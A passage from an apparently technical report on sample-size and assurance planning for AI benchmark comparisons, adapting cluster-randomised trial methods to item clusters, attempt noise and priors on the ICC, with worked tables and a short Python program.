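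For AI agents, the equivalent is the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and turns its output into actions. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) separated these sources of variation in 22 agent benchmarks. Rankings of fixed combinations of model and scaffold had a reliability of 0.935 to 0.994, but rankings of the underlying models had a reliability of only 0.148 to 0.841, because some models did better with one scaffold than with another. Nine of the benchmarks came from a leaderboard with only two or three scaffolds for each, and even unlimited tasks would have raised the reliability of model rankings by at most 0.097.

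Whole benchmarks can also act as clusters. Hardy and colleagues estimate that spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one would raise the reliability of a general ranking from 0.44 to 0.75. In *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), the interaction between model and benchmark made up about 59% of the random variance in safety scores, though that estimate comes from only five models and four benchmarks.

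Hardy and colleagues also come closer to assurance than the planning methods in the previous section. They estimate the variances with a Bayesian model and recalculate a proposed design's reliability for each draw from the posterior distribution, so their projections include the uncertainty about the variances. However, they project the reliability of a ranking, not the chance of detecting a target difference. Their variances are also on the log-odds scale, so a planner would have to convert them to use them in Miller's formula.

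### Few clusters of unequal size

A trial planner can try to recruit more hospitals, but someone using an existing benchmark has to accept the clusters it contains, and there may be very few. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) notes that benchmarks often draw their items from only two to ten sources. If each category has a single source, the results can't show how much sources differ, however many items there are.

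Unequal cluster sizes make this worse. Suppose a benchmark has 500 coding tasks from ten software projects, with 230 tasks from one project and 30 from each of the others. For the cluster-level interaction, the effective number of clusters is 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares, or about 4.1, so the benchmark is little better than one with four projects of equal size. The evaluator could weight each project equally in the average, but this would change what the score measures and make it depend more on the small projects.

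With so few clusters, the t-test's stricter threshold also matters. It is 2.16 standard errors for 14 clusters and 2.78 for five, instead of 1.96.

A trial's hospitals are normally a small part of all the hospitals where doctors might use the treatment, but a benchmark may already include most of the sources that exist. This helps the evaluator, because the correction for a finite list then reduces the cluster-level term. If only 12 suitable sources exist and the benchmark uses ten of them, the term falls by five-sixths. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* finds that this correction dominates in benchmarks with small pools of sources.

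### Where the cluster trial returns

Researchers often use a benchmark to compare two ways of training a model. They train one model with each method, evaluate both on the same items and run a paired test. The test can show that one model is better than the other, but the researchers' claim is about the methods, and they have only one training run from each.

A training run is nested in its method, as a hospital is nested in its trial arm. Retraining with a different random seed would produce a somewhat different model, and the change would affect many items at once. The usual calculation treats noise as independent across items, so, as Wang points out, it doesn't work for training seeds. In a comparison of models that differed only in their seeds, one benchmark showed more significant differences than chance would produce, and another showed fewer.

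With R training runs per method, the variance of the difference gains a term of 2σ²_run / R, where σ²_run is the variance between runs. If runs of the same method differ with a standard deviation of one point, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of at least 1.4 points, however many items the benchmark has. Detecting a two-point difference between the methods with 80% power would take four runs of each by the normal approximation, or six with a t-test, even with no measurement error. With one run per method, the researchers can't estimate σ²_run, just as trialists with one hospital in each arm can't estimate the variance between hospitals.

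Randomised studies of people working with or without AI are even closer to medical trials. If researchers give an AI system to some teams and not others, the study is a cluster trial, and differences between teams add fully to the uncertainty in the comparison. If they assign people individually within each team, it is a multisite trial, and differences between teams add uncertainty only to the extent that the benefit of AI varies between them.

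Tasks can add another level of clustering. When everyone does the same tasks, task difficulty cancels out, but each person's skill does not, because each person works either with AI or without it. Several tasks by the same person then form a cluster. Having each person do some tasks with AI and some without could remove differences in skill, but what people learn while using the AI may help them afterwards. For studies that assign whole teams, or that measure each person several times in one arm, a planner can use the method of Williamson and colleagues unchanged, with a prior on the ordinary ICC.

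## Where could a prior on an evaluation's variance come from?

Trial planners get a prior on a variance mainly by asking experts or by combining estimates from past studies. Someone planning an AI evaluation can do both, but the questions for the experts need rewording, and many published figures describe variation that cancels out when two models attempt the same items.

### Asking about patients instead of variances

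Few people can judge a variance directly, so Alhussain and Oakley ask instead about a proportion of patients, which a doctor can picture. In their arthritis example, the expert supposes that the drug works as she expects and lowers C-reactive protein by 0.4 on average, compared with 0 in the control arm. She then estimates the proportion of treated patients whose level would fall by less than 0.2, which is too little to be a worthwhile benefit.

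If outcomes follow a normal curve, the answer ω determines the standard deviation:

σ = (0.2 − 0.4) / Φ⁻¹(ω)

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ, so Φ⁻¹(0.2) is −0.84. The expert's range of 20% to 40% gives standard deviations of 0.24 and 0.8. Alhussain and Oakley treat these as the 5th and 95th percentiles of her belief and fit a gamma distribution to the precision, 1/σ². A log-normal distribution would fit the two points equally well, and in their experience the choice makes little difference to the assurance.

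In older methods, the expert sees imaginary data and says how her opinion would change. Alhussain and Oakley avoid this because people are unlikely to revise their opinions exactly as Bayes' theorem requires and may ignore the sample size.

Their own question is sensitive to small changes in the expert's answer when that answer is near 50%. If she had put her upper limit at 45% instead of 40%, the upper standard deviation would have been 1.6 instead of 0.8, which would require four times as many patients. A threshold further from the expected average makes the standard deviation less sensitive to her answer.

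Alhussain and Oakley also check a prior by simulating very small trials. If the expert had answered 5% to 10%, the prior would have implied a 41% chance that a trial with one patient per arm would nearly settle whether the drug works. That is implausible, so the planner should ask the expert again.

### Weighting past studies

ICONS was a feasibility trial of incontinence care after stroke. The planners of the larger cluster trial meant to follow it relied on past studies, including ICONS itself. *Determining the sample size for a cluster-randomised trial using knowledge elicitation* (Tishkovskaya, Sutton and colleagues, 2023) reports that they found 34 ICC estimates in 16 trials. The estimates ranged from 0 to 0.4, and most came from trials that did not study incontinence care.

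Eight members of the trial team, including nurses, researchers and a stroke survivor, judged how relevant each trial and each outcome was. They discussed a few examples together, then gave their weights privately. A hierarchical model, which treats the studies as different but related, combined the estimates:

logit(true ICC) ~ Normal(study mean, σ_w² / outcome weight)

study mean ~ Normal(overall mean, σ_b² / study weight)

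Using the logit (the log-odds) keeps every ICC between 0 and 1. Dividing by a small weight makes the variance larger, so a less relevant study can lie further from the overall mean and influences it less. The model also allows for the sampling error in each estimate.

The resulting 95% interval, 0.00131 to 0.330, is wide mainly because the true ICCs differed between studies. The between-study standard deviation was about 1.16 in log-odds. Around the median ICC of 0.0296, that variation alone would spread the ICCs of new studies from about 0.003 to 0.23. Adding more studies would estimate the average more precisely, but would not make the next trial's ICC much more predictable.

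The experts disagreed considerably, especially about the more relevant studies. Two of them scored poorly for agreement and reliability, so Tishkovskaya and colleagues gave each of those two a weight of 2% and each of the other six 16%. This is debatable, because an expert who disagrees with colleagues may still be right, and the team had no correct weights to check against. They also recommend including studies of doubtful relevance, because their model fitted worse when they kept only the most relevant trials. That is modest evidence, since the two fits used different sets of data.

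### Questions an evaluator could answer

For a benchmark on which each answer is right or wrong, a good question is: on what share of items would the weaker model be right and the stronger one wrong? Call this share q. If the stronger model leads by δ overall, it must win on a share q + δ. With one attempt per item, the variance of the difference is then

V = 2q + δ − δ²

Wang gives the same formula in terms of the two models' win rates. For a target difference of 3 points, 80% power and a two-sided 5% test, the formula gives these sample sizes for independent items.

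| Items on which only the weaker model is right | V | Items needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.069 | about 600 |
| 5% | 0.129 | about 1,130 |
| 10% | 0.229 | about 2,000 |

A small error in the answer matters less here than in the question about patients, because V rises only linearly with q. The value of q also has a limit, since the weaker model can't win on more items than the stronger one gets wrong. If the models have accuracies of 80% and 83% and their successes are independent, q is 0.80 × 0.17, or about 14%. The same items are usually hard for both models, so a sensible answer will be well below that.

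If the models will make several attempts at each item, the planner also needs to separate attempt noise from the interaction variance. The planner can do this by also asking on what share of items a model's result would change if it attempted every item twice. Half that share is the model's attempt noise, σ². Suppose q is 5% and each model would change its result on 8% of items. Each model's σ² is then 0.04, and subtracting both from 0.129 leaves an interaction variance, ω², of 0.049. If q were 2%, the subtraction would give a negative number, so the two answers would contradict each other.

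Clusters require a third question, in the same form as Alhussain and Oakley's. If the stronger model's true lead averages 3 points across subjects, in what share of subjects would the other model truly be ahead? If the leads are normally distributed, an answer of 20% implies a standard deviation of 3.6 points, and 35% implies 7.8 points. As with the patients, answers near 50% deserve suspicion.

Alhussain and Oakley's example uses a made-up expert, so it shows how to turn an expert's answers into a prior but not how accurate such answers are. Evaluators have an advantage over doctors because they can often compare their answers with the item-by-item results of earlier models.

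### What past evaluations show

The easiest figures to find are for single models. The design effect is the square of the ratio of Miller's clustered standard error to the naive one, which ignores clusters. The ICCs in this table are this report's own rough estimates, calculated from the design effect and the average cluster size, assuming clusters of equal size.

| Benchmark | Cluster | Average items per cluster | Clustered / naive standard error | Implied ICC |
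|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | Passage | 16.4 | 3.05 | about 0.5 |
| MGSM | Problem, in ten languages | 10 | 1.88 | about 0.3 |
| RACE-H | Passage | 3.3 | 1.10 | about 0.1 |

If DROP's passages vary in size, its ICC is lower: about 0.43, for instance, if the standard deviation of their sizes is half the average. All three ICCs are well above the 0.0296 that the stroke trial's planners used. They are calculated from raw scores, so they could help to plan a test of one model against a threshold, but they provide little information about ω².

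Wang measured the variance that a paired comparison does need, for more than 100,000 pairs of models on many benchmarks. With one attempt per item, the variance of the difference between two models of similar accuracy p was usually close to

V ≈ p(1 − p)

An unpaired comparison would have about twice that variance, which is consistent with Kotawala's finding that unpaired comparisons typically needed 2.15 times as many items. For models at 80% and 83%, the rule gives a V of about 0.15 and implies that the weaker model outscores the stronger one on about 6% of items.

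Wang explains the rule with a simple theory. Each item has its own probability of success, the same for both models, and these probabilities follow a Beta(p, 1 − p) distribution, which puts most of them near 0 or 1. Each model's attempt noise then averages p(1 − p)/2, so the total for both models is p(1 − p). Because the models have the same probability of success on every item, ω² is zero. The rule can therefore supply a prior for the total variance with one attempt per item, but not for the part that remains after many attempts.

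There is less evidence about ω², the variance that comes from the choice of items. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang puts the paired standard error for typical models at about 4 points with one attempt per problem, and at 1 to 2 points after averaging over many attempts. The averaged figure implies an ω² of roughly 0.02 to 0.07, less than the 1/9 in Miller's worked example. On MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, the choice of items typically produced less than half as much standard error as attempt noise did, so ω² was typically less than a quarter of the two models' combined attempt-noise variance.

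The split between attempt noise and variation between items also depends on the sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, attempt noise was larger than variation between items at a temperature of 0.8 and smaller at 0.2, but the total hardly changed. A planner can therefore borrow a total variance from past results more safely than the separate parts.

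Wang notes exceptions to the rule. When models do little better than guessing on multiple-choice tests, the variance is closer to that of two unrelated models. Two entries on a coding leaderboard differed far less than the rule predicts, because one entry's answers were filtered from the other's. All the data come from tests with right and wrong answers. Wang also did not correct for clusters, so the measurements provide no prior for ω_c², the interaction variance between clusters.

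*AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) reports something closer to an ICC for differences. The experiment tested whether AI judges change their verdict on an item after a run of mostly "yes" or mostly "no" answers. Each score was the shift from the model's verdict on the same item without that history, which largely removed the item's general tendency to get a "yes". The ICC was still 0.066 for items and 0.026 for models.

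Each of the 63 items supplied about 133 scores, so even an ICC of 0.066 produced a design effect of about 9.7. The 8,387 scores therefore carried roughly as much information as 870 independent ones. Temkit compared two conditions for the same model, not two models, so this ICC is only a loose guide to a benchmark comparison. It does show that subtracting a baseline need not remove the clustering.

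Published ICCs for AI agents use another kind of cluster, repeated attempts at the same question. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) had agents attempt each question up to 64 times. The ICC ranged from 0.304 to 0.774 on GAIA, a test of multi-step tasks that often require tools, and from about 0.50 to 0.71 on FRAMES, a test of finding and combining information. A high ICC means that an agent tends to get the same result each time it attempts a question. Wang's Beta distribution implies an ICC of 0.5 whatever the accuracy, which is within both ranges but a poor guess for the highest and lowest values.

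A planner can use these figures to decide when extra attempts are worthwhile, but not to estimate how one agent's lead over another varies between questions. The figures also come from few questions, since GAIA's hardest level has only 26 and the FRAMES sample had 50.

Faulty data can make a variance look smaller than it is. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) had nine AI judges score the answers of 42 AI systems, running each judgement three times. At first, 99.8% of the repeats were identical, because the service was returning stored responses instead of running the judge again. A planner who trusted those results would have set the judges' run-to-run noise close to zero.

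### Turning past results into a distribution

An assurance calculation requires a whole distribution for each variance, which a hierarchical Bayesian model gives and a table of single estimates from past results does not. HiBayES, the software framework that Luettgau and colleagues built at the UK AI Security Institute, fits such models to evaluation results.

In the simplest version, each domain, such as coding or reasoning, has its own success rate in log-odds. These rates vary around a common average with standard deviation σ, which is unknown and has a half-normal prior (the positive half of a normal curve). The software uses MCMC to draw thousands of sets of values compatible with the results, and each set includes a value of σ. The values of σ from all the sets form a distribution for σ.

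Luettgau and colleagues use the draws to report how well models perform. A planner could instead use them to calculate assurance, computing the power once for each draw. Because the HiBayES variances are in log-odds, the planner would first use each draw to simulate item scores and calculate their variance. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) similarly calculates reliability from draws of the variances instead of from one estimate of each.

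HiBayES's published model for comparing two language models gives each language model its own set of domain effects, so the variance of those effects mixes shared difficulty with the interaction between language model and domain. To use HiBayES for this purpose, the planner would need to add a shared effect across all language models for each item and cluster, so that the interaction has its own variance.

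The starting prior also matters much more for a variance than for an average score. In one example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 47% on coding and 84% on reasoning, a difference of 1.8 in log-odds. The prior for σ was a half-normal with a scale of 0.1, which makes values above 0.2 unlikely. The two rates have a standard deviation of about 1.26 in log-odds, but by this report's calculation the posterior for σ would centre on about 0.35. The tight prior barely affects the estimated scores, which were the purpose of the example, because each domain has thousands of items. But a planner who reused the posterior for σ would be badly overconfident, and should start from a much wider prior.

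The shape of the distribution can also be wrong. When Luettgau and colleagues ran several models on GAIA, they found many tasks that a model solved either always or never. A beta-binomial model, which allows success rates to cluster near 0 and 1, fitted the results better than an ordinary binomial one.

The planner needs the variance for a new pair of models, not the average over past pairs, so the prior should include how much the variance differs between pairs, as in the synthesis for the stroke trial. Ten past models make 45 pairs, but each model appears in nine of them, so they contain far less information than 45 independent comparisons. Estimates from only a few models are very uncertain. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, the estimated reliability of a safety ranking was 0.37 with six models, with an interval from 0 to 0.89.

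### Do old models predict new ones?

Every method based on past results assumes that the next comparison will resemble earlier ones. Patients with a given disease change slowly, but a new AI model can be far more accurate than its predecessors. A change in accuracy, p, by itself changes the total variance of a right-or-wrong score, which is p(1 − p).

Mustahsan and colleagues' results allow a small test of this. On the hardest GAIA questions, a search agent based on GPT-4o had an accuracy of 6.6% and an ICC of 0.304. With GPT-5, the accuracy was 44.2% and the ICC 0.629. The table compares three predictions of GPT-5's attempt noise with the value implied by its results. The calculations are this report's own. Two of the predictions use GPT-5's actual accuracy, so they assume that the planner had forecast it correctly.

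| Basis | Attempt noise, σ² |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o's attempt noise, unchanged | 0.043 |
| GPT-4o's ICC, at GPT-5's accuracy | 0.172 |
| Wang's Beta distribution, at GPT-5's accuracy | 0.123 |
| GPT-5's own results | 0.092 |

Copying the old variance gives less than half the true value, and copying the old ICC gives nearly double. Wang's rule is the closest of the three, but it is still about a third too high. Mustahsan and colleagues describe GPT-5 as the more consistent agent. Its ICC was higher because the variation between questions grew about eightfold, but its attempt noise was also more than twice as large. This is one pair of agents on 26 questions, but it suggests that a planner should first put a prior on the new models' accuracy and then derive the variance from it. Luettgau and colleagues point out that earlier models from the same family or developer can help the planner guess that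 accuracy.

The link between accuracy and variance is strongest on benchmarks that models have nearly mastered. By Wang's rule, V falls from 0.24 at 60% accuracy to under 0.05 at 95%, so a prior based on older models could be five times too high. Such benchmarks still need many items, because the differences worth detecting also shrink. Under the same rule, showing that a model has halved an error rate takes about 100 items if the original rate was 20% and about 770 if it was 3%.

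A planner can also make the opposite mistake and set the variance too low. Claude Opus's perfect record in Lamberti's code-review experiment, for instance, would give a variance of zero, and a prior fixed at zero would make success appear certain for an evaluation of any size. The planner could instead use the limit on q to set the prior. If the stronger model gets 3% of items wrong, the weaker model wins on between 0% and 3% of items, so the prior can cover that range.

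How closely the two models are related also matters, mainly when they make many attempts at each item. Wang compared training runs that started from the same checkpoint (a saved version of a model) on 500 software-repair tasks. The standard error from the choice of tasks was about a sixth of that from attempt noise, so ω² was only about 3% of the combined attempt noise. For separately developed models on MATH500, the limit was 25%. With one attempt per item, attempt noise would account for most of the variance in both cases, and even two copies of the same model would often disagree. With 36 attempts, a planner who applied a prior from unrelated models to two related checkpoints could request several times as many items as needed.

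Past variances are a fair guide only if the scoring method is the same, because a change in scoring can matter as much as a change of models. Anand used nine judges, including a deliberately weak one and an outdated one, and calculated that a single judge's reliability on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, could reach at most 0.60 (95% interval 0.46 to 0.72), even with unlimited items. With only the six current judges, the limit was 0.80. This is outside the interval, which covered the uncertainty from a limited sample of data but not the effect of choosing different judges. When the judges picked the better of two answers instead of giving each a mark, the limit rose to 0.986.

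In Anand's results, the variance between systems, which reflects how much they really differ in quality, had an interval wider than 100% of its value. The smallest detectable difference, which depends only on the interactions and the noise, had an interval of about 7% either way. A planner who fixes the target difference needs only quantities that depend on the interactions and the noise, and so doesn't need the variance between systems, which is the least precisely estimated from past data.

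Evaluators with enough old results can test their prior before relying on it. They can fit it to models released before some date, then check what share of the variances for later pairs of models fall inside its 90% interval. If far fewer than 90% do, the prior is too narrow or in the wrong place, and testing the older models on more items won't correct it.

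## What would an assurance calculation for a benchmark comparison look like?

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether one model is better than another at reading comprehension. The benchmark will consist of short passages with ten questions on each, and both models will attempt every question four times. The evaluator has to decide how many passages to write. The calculation below is an original illustration with these inputs:

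- The target difference, δ, is 0.03, or three percentage points.
- The interaction variance, ω², is 1/9.
- Each model's attempt noise, σ², is 1/6.
- The ICC of the true differences is 0.02, 0.1 or 0.3, with probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25%.

The two variances come from Miller's examples. Wang's measurements suggest that 1/9 is somewhat high. A full calculation would also put priors on both variances, but this one treats only the ICC as uncertain so that its effect is easy to see.

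In this example, the ICC is the share of the 1/9 variance that lies between passages, excluding attempt noise. If the stronger model leads by three points on average and its leads across passages are normally distributed, the weaker model would truly be ahead on 26% of passages at an ICC of 0.02, 39% at 0.1 and 43% at 0.3.

### From the ICC to the number of passages

The first step is to find the variance per question, V, for each possible ICC:

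V = (1/9) × (1 + 9 × ICC) + 1/12

The first term is the interaction variance multiplied by the design effect for clusters of ten. The second is the attempt noise of both models, 1/6 + 1/6, divided by four attempts. Clustering does not inflate the second term, because the noise is independent across attempts.

With C passages there are 10C questions, so the power at a given ICC is

power = Φ(0.03 × √(10C / V) − 1.96)

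The last step is to average the three powers, using the prior probabilities as weights. The table does this for three sizes of benchmark.

| ICC | Probability | V | Power, 170 passages | Power, 257 passages | Power, 278 passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 25% | 0.214 | 76% | 91% | 93% |
| 0.1 | 50% | 0.294 | 63% | 80% | 83% |
| 0.3 | 25% | 0.494 | 42% | 58% | 61% |
| Assurance | | | 61% | 77% | 80% |

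An evaluator who ignored clustering would set the ICC to zero and write 170 passages. That benchmark falls short of 80% power even at the lowest ICC in the prior, and its assurance is 61%. Plugging in the most likely ICC, 0.1, gives 257 passages and an assurance of 77%. An assurance of 80% requires 278 passages.

Most of the increase, 87 passages, comes from allowing for clustering. Averaging over the ICC adds another 21. An evaluator who plugged in the prior's mean ICC, 0.13, would get 283 passages, so in this case a well-chosen single value gives almost the same sample size as the whole distribution. The distribution also shows that with 278 passages there is still a one-in-four chance that the power is only about 61%. Guarding fully against an ICC of 0.3 would take 432 passages.

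An evaluator can easily take the wrong ICC from an earlier evaluation. If the models attempted each question once, attempt noise makes up most of the variance of the differences, and a true ICC of 0.1 appears as 0.025. Using 0.025 in the formula for V would give 192 passages instead of 257. The evaluator should either remove the attempt noise from the old estimate or apply the design effect to the total variance of a single attempt.

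### How much the worst case matters

The prior's upper value of 0.3 is the hardest number to defend because few published results report an ICC for differences between models. The next table varies either that value or its probability. When its probability changes, the probability of the middle value, 0.1, changes by the same amount in the opposite direction.

| Prior | Passages for 80% assurance | Passages for 90% assurance |
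|---|---|---|
| Original | 278 | 388 |
| Worst ICC is 0.2 | 260 | 355 |
| Worst ICC is 0.5 | 309 | 458 |
| ICC of 0.3 has a probability of 10% | 254 | 348 |
| ICC of 0.3 has a probability of 40% | 305 | 430 |

For 80% assurance, the required number of passages ranges from 254 to 309, about 10% either side of the original figure. The range is wider for 90% assurance, because the study then needs reasonably high power in the bad case too. Raising the worst ICC from 0.3 to 0.5 adds 31 passages for 80% assurance and 70 for 90%.

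Changing the lower end of the prior from 0.02 to zero reduces the number of passages only from 278 to 274. An evaluator with limited time to collect evidence should therefore spend it finding out how high the ICC could be.

### A benchmark that cannot grow

Many evaluators use an existing benchmark. Suppose it has 150 passages of the same kind, with ten questions each, and the evaluator can change only the number of attempts.

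| Attempts per question by each model | Assurance with 150 passages |
|---|---|
| 1 | 34% |
| 2 | 46% |
| 4 | 56% |
| 10 | 63% |
| 40 | 68% |
| Unlimited | 69% |

The limit comes from the interaction variance, which more attempts do not reduce. Even with unlimited attempts, at an ICC of 0.1 the difference between the models has a standard error of 1.2 points, because a different set of 150 passages would have favoured one model or the other by a different amount. The target of three points is then about 2.5 standard errors, short of the 2.8 needed for 80% power. As attempts increase, power in the three cases levels off at 89%, 72% and 44%, which average to 69%.

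For multiple-choice questions that a model answers without reasoning first, Miller suggests scoring the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer. This removes attempt noise in a single run, which is enough to match the last row of the table but not to improve on it.

The owner of a finished benchmark cannot add clusters as a trial planner can, so the ceiling on assurance depends on the benchmark as well as the prior. The owner can still proceed honestly in three ways.

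The evaluator can accept a larger target difference. With 150 passages and four attempts, the smallest difference that gives 80% assurance is about 4.1 points, and unlimited attempts would lower it to 3.5.

Another option is to narrow the claim to these 1,500 questions. The interaction variance then drops out, and four attempts give 98% power to detect a true three-point difference on those questions.

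The third option is to write more passages. Even with unlimited attempts, 80% assurance takes 204 of them.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) shows a similar limit in an analysis of 200 questions from the MMLU benchmark. Differences between questions made up about 80% of the variance, so the best plan was to add questions first. A strategy of asking each question once, with one prompt, stopped improving when the questions ran out. The paper's own strategy then varied the wording of the prompt, a source of error that repeating the same wording would have missed.

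### Clusters, items or attempts?

An evaluator with money to extend the benchmark can do so in three ways. The current design has 150 passages, ten questions per passage and four attempts per question. Each of the following changes doubles the total to 12,000 attempts per model.

| Change | Assurance |
|---|---|
| None | 56% |
| Eight attempts per question instead of four | 62% |
| 20 questions per passage instead of ten | 71% |
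| 300 passages instead of 150 | 83% |

Adding new passages helps most because it reduces every part of the variance. Even with unlimited questions about the original 150 passages, assurance would level off at about 85%.

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* measured the same pattern on GSM-Symbolic, a set of maths problems generated from templates. For one model's score on 100 problems, the standard deviation was 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from ten. Doubling the problems per template from five to ten would have lowered the standard deviation by only about 2%. The effect was so strong because the ICC of the raw scores was about 0.74. Much of the variance between templates would cancel in a comparison of two models, so the figures show the direction of the effect in a comparison but not its size.

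The results also apply to evaluators who run part of a large benchmark to save money. They should spread the sample over as many clusters as possible. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of software-repair tasks, 40 tasks from two code repositories gave about as much information as 26 tasks drawn at random from the whole benchmark.

Attempts are usually much cheaper than new passages, though, so the best plan depends on prices. If a total budget pays for clusters, items and attempts at fixed prices, the variance is smallest when

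attempts per item = √[(σ²_A + σ²_B) / ω_i² × (price of an item / price of an attempt)]

items per cluster = √[ω_i² / ω_c² × (price of a cluster / price of an item)]

Here ω_c² and ω_i² are the between-cluster and within-cluster parts of ω², and the price of an attempt covers one attempt by each model. At an ICC of 0.1, four attempts per question are best if writing a question costs about five times as much as having both models attempt it, and ten questions per passage are best if a passage costs about 11 times as much as a question. At the same prices, the best number of questions per passage would be about 23 with an ICC of 0.02 and five with an ICC of 0.3. Because the evaluator does not know the ICC, it is safer to calculate the assurance for several designs that cost the same and pick the one with the highest assurance.

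When the items already exist and cost nothing to use, the best design under the first formula makes as few attempts as possible at each item until the items run out. *Agentic RAG Evaluation* (Ning, Li and Kong, 2026) tested this on AI agents that search the web before answering. It compared two search strategies under three designs, each using about 34 million tokens (the units of text a model processes).

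| Questions | Search runs per question | Answers per search run | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 446 | 2 | 1 | 1.03 points |
| 298 | 3 | 1 | 1.18 points |
| 174 | 2 | 5 | 1.54 points |

The design with the most questions was the most precise, but it used more than twice as many searches as the 174-question design. When Ning and colleagues measured cost in money instead of tokens, they could not tell which of those two designs was the better value. The 446-question design still beat the 298-question design as long as searches cost no more than a dollar per thousand.

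They also estimated, from two search runs on each of 48 questions, that differences between questions made up 70% of the variance of a single result. With five runs on the same questions, the estimate fell to 32%. An evaluator who treated the first figure as known would have planned too few repeated runs, which is a reason to put a prior on the split between ω² and σ² too.

Setting the sampling temperature to zero reduces attempt noise but may not reduce the standard error. When Ning and colleagues tried it on the final answers, repeated answers disagreed 3.4% of the time instead of 14.3%, yet the standard error hardly changed. Miller explains why with a true-or-false test on which a model's chances of success are spread evenly between 0 and 1. At a temperature of zero, the model always gives its likelier answer, so it gets each question either always right or always wrong. The variance between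 questions triples, from 1/12 to 1/4, and more attempts can't reduce it.

### The calculation as code

This short Python program reproduces the main result. It tries larger and larger benchmarks until the assurance reaches 80%.

```python
from math import sqrt
from statistics import NormalDist

Phi = NormalDist().cdf
prior = [(0.02, 0.25), (0.10, 0.50), (0.30, 0.25)]  # (ICC, probability)

def assurance(C, m=10, K=4, delta=0.03, omega2=1/9, sigma2=1/6):
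    total = 0
    for icc, prob in prior:
        V = omega2 * (1 + (m - 1) * icc) + 2 * sigma2 / K
        total += prob * Phi(delta * sqrt(C * m / V) - 1.96)
    return total

C = 2
while assurance(C) < 0.80:
    C += 1
print(C)  # 278
```

Setting C to 150 and K to `float("inf")` gives the 69% ceiling. For a continuous prior, the list can hold 10,000 random draws, each with a probability of 1/10,000. If ω² and σ² are uncertain too, each entry should contain a value for all three, drawn together. A t-test needs about two more passages than the program calculates. That difference is negligible here but would matter with a dozen clusters.

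### When the normal approximation fails

The program assumes that the average difference follows a normal curve and that the analyst can estimate its standard error well. Both assumptions are reasonable for a few hundred passages. Kotawala checked the formula on three real pairs of models by drawing 1,000 samples from each pair's results, each of the size that the formula gave for 80% power. The test detected the difference in about 77% to 83% of the samples.

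The normal approximation is less reliable for small benchmarks. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated evaluations of a single model and found that a nominal 95% confidence interval based on the normal curve contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less often with fewer. If a model gets every question right, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point at 100%, even though the model might still fail on other questions.

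The effect on power can be calculated exactly in the following example. Suppose model A is always right and model B is right 95% of the time, on 100 independent questions with one attempt each. The usual formula gives a paired comparison 63% power, but the actual power depends on the test. McNemar's test uses only the questions that exactly one model gets right, and measures whether they favour one model more than chance would explain. Here they all favour A, so the power depends on how many such questions the test requires for a significant result.

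| Version of McNemar's test | Questions needed, all favouring A | True power |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 4 | 74% |
| Mid-p | 5 | 56% |
| Exact | 6 | 38% |

The first version has the highest power because it is too lenient. If two equally good models disagreed on four questions, the same model would be right on all four one time in eight. This version would count that as a significant difference, so its false positive rate would be far above the nominal 5%. The exact version is strict enough but has less power than it could. The mid-p version, which counts only half the probability of the observed result, is a compromise between them.

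The choice between the normal and exact versions of the test can matter even on a large benchmark when the result is close to the significance threshold. In Kotawala's example, two models were 0.46 points apart on the 10,042 questions of HellaSwag, a common-sense benchmark. The normal version gave a p-value of 0.049 and the exact version 0.054, so only the first was significant at the 5% level.

Researchers disagree about which method to use for small samples. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian intervals. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) reports simulations with 15 to 100 items and recommends the mid-p test for yes-or-no scores, along with Bonett and Price's interval, which adjusts the usual formula. In those simulations, that interval had better worst-case coverage and controlled false positives better than Bowyer and colleagues' Bayesian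 method.

Bowyer and colleagues and Arawjo disagree partly because they measure success differently. Bowyer and colleagues mainly report coverage averaged over many possible accuracies, drawn from the same uniform distribution their method uses as its prior. A Bayesian interval is bound to do well on that measure, although they also report good results when the two distributions differ. An evaluator who has to promise a 5% false-positive rate whatever the true accuracies are should care more about the worst case, which favours Arawjo's advice. But that advice covers only single attempts at unrelated items.

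Clusters make the problem harder because the sample size that matters is the number of clusters. In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations of small clustered benchmarks, the standard correction for clustering still gave intervals that were too narrow. The cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole clusters, also fails when there are few of them. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* found that the bootstrap's nominal 95% intervals on GSM-Symbolic contained the true score 97% of the time with 50 templates but 85% with ten. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, studied texts grouped by author and found that accurate intervals needed two corrections, one for the smaller effective number of texts and one for the degrees of freedom, which set the stricter threshold of a t-test.

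No fixed evaluation size makes the normal formula safe. Wang applies it above 100 questions, while Bowyer and colleagues deliberately avoid naming a cut-off. If there are few clusters, or scores are near 0% or 100%, the evaluator can check the formula by simulating whole data sets.

### Simulating whole data sets

Bowyer and colleagues describe one way to simulate clustered scores for a single model and another to simulate paired scores for two. A benchmark comparison needs both at once, and also an interaction between model and cluster, which the regression of Mandujano Reyes leaves out. Extending the paired method is enough. Give every attempt a hidden score, and count the attempt as correct if the hidden score is above zero:

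hidden score = Φ⁻¹(model's accuracy) + cluster + item + model-by-cluster + model-by-item + attempt

The last five terms are independent normal draws with a mean of zero, and their variances add up to 1. The two models share the cluster and item draws but have separate draws for the other three. Whatever the split between the five variances, each model's average accuracy over endless items is exactly the value in the first term, so the evaluator can fix the true difference at the target. The procedure is then:

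1. Choose the number of clusters, items and attempts, and the test that the analyst will use.
2. Draw model B's accuracy from the prior, and set model A's accuracy 0.03 higher.
3. Draw the five variances from the prior and rescale them to add up to 1.
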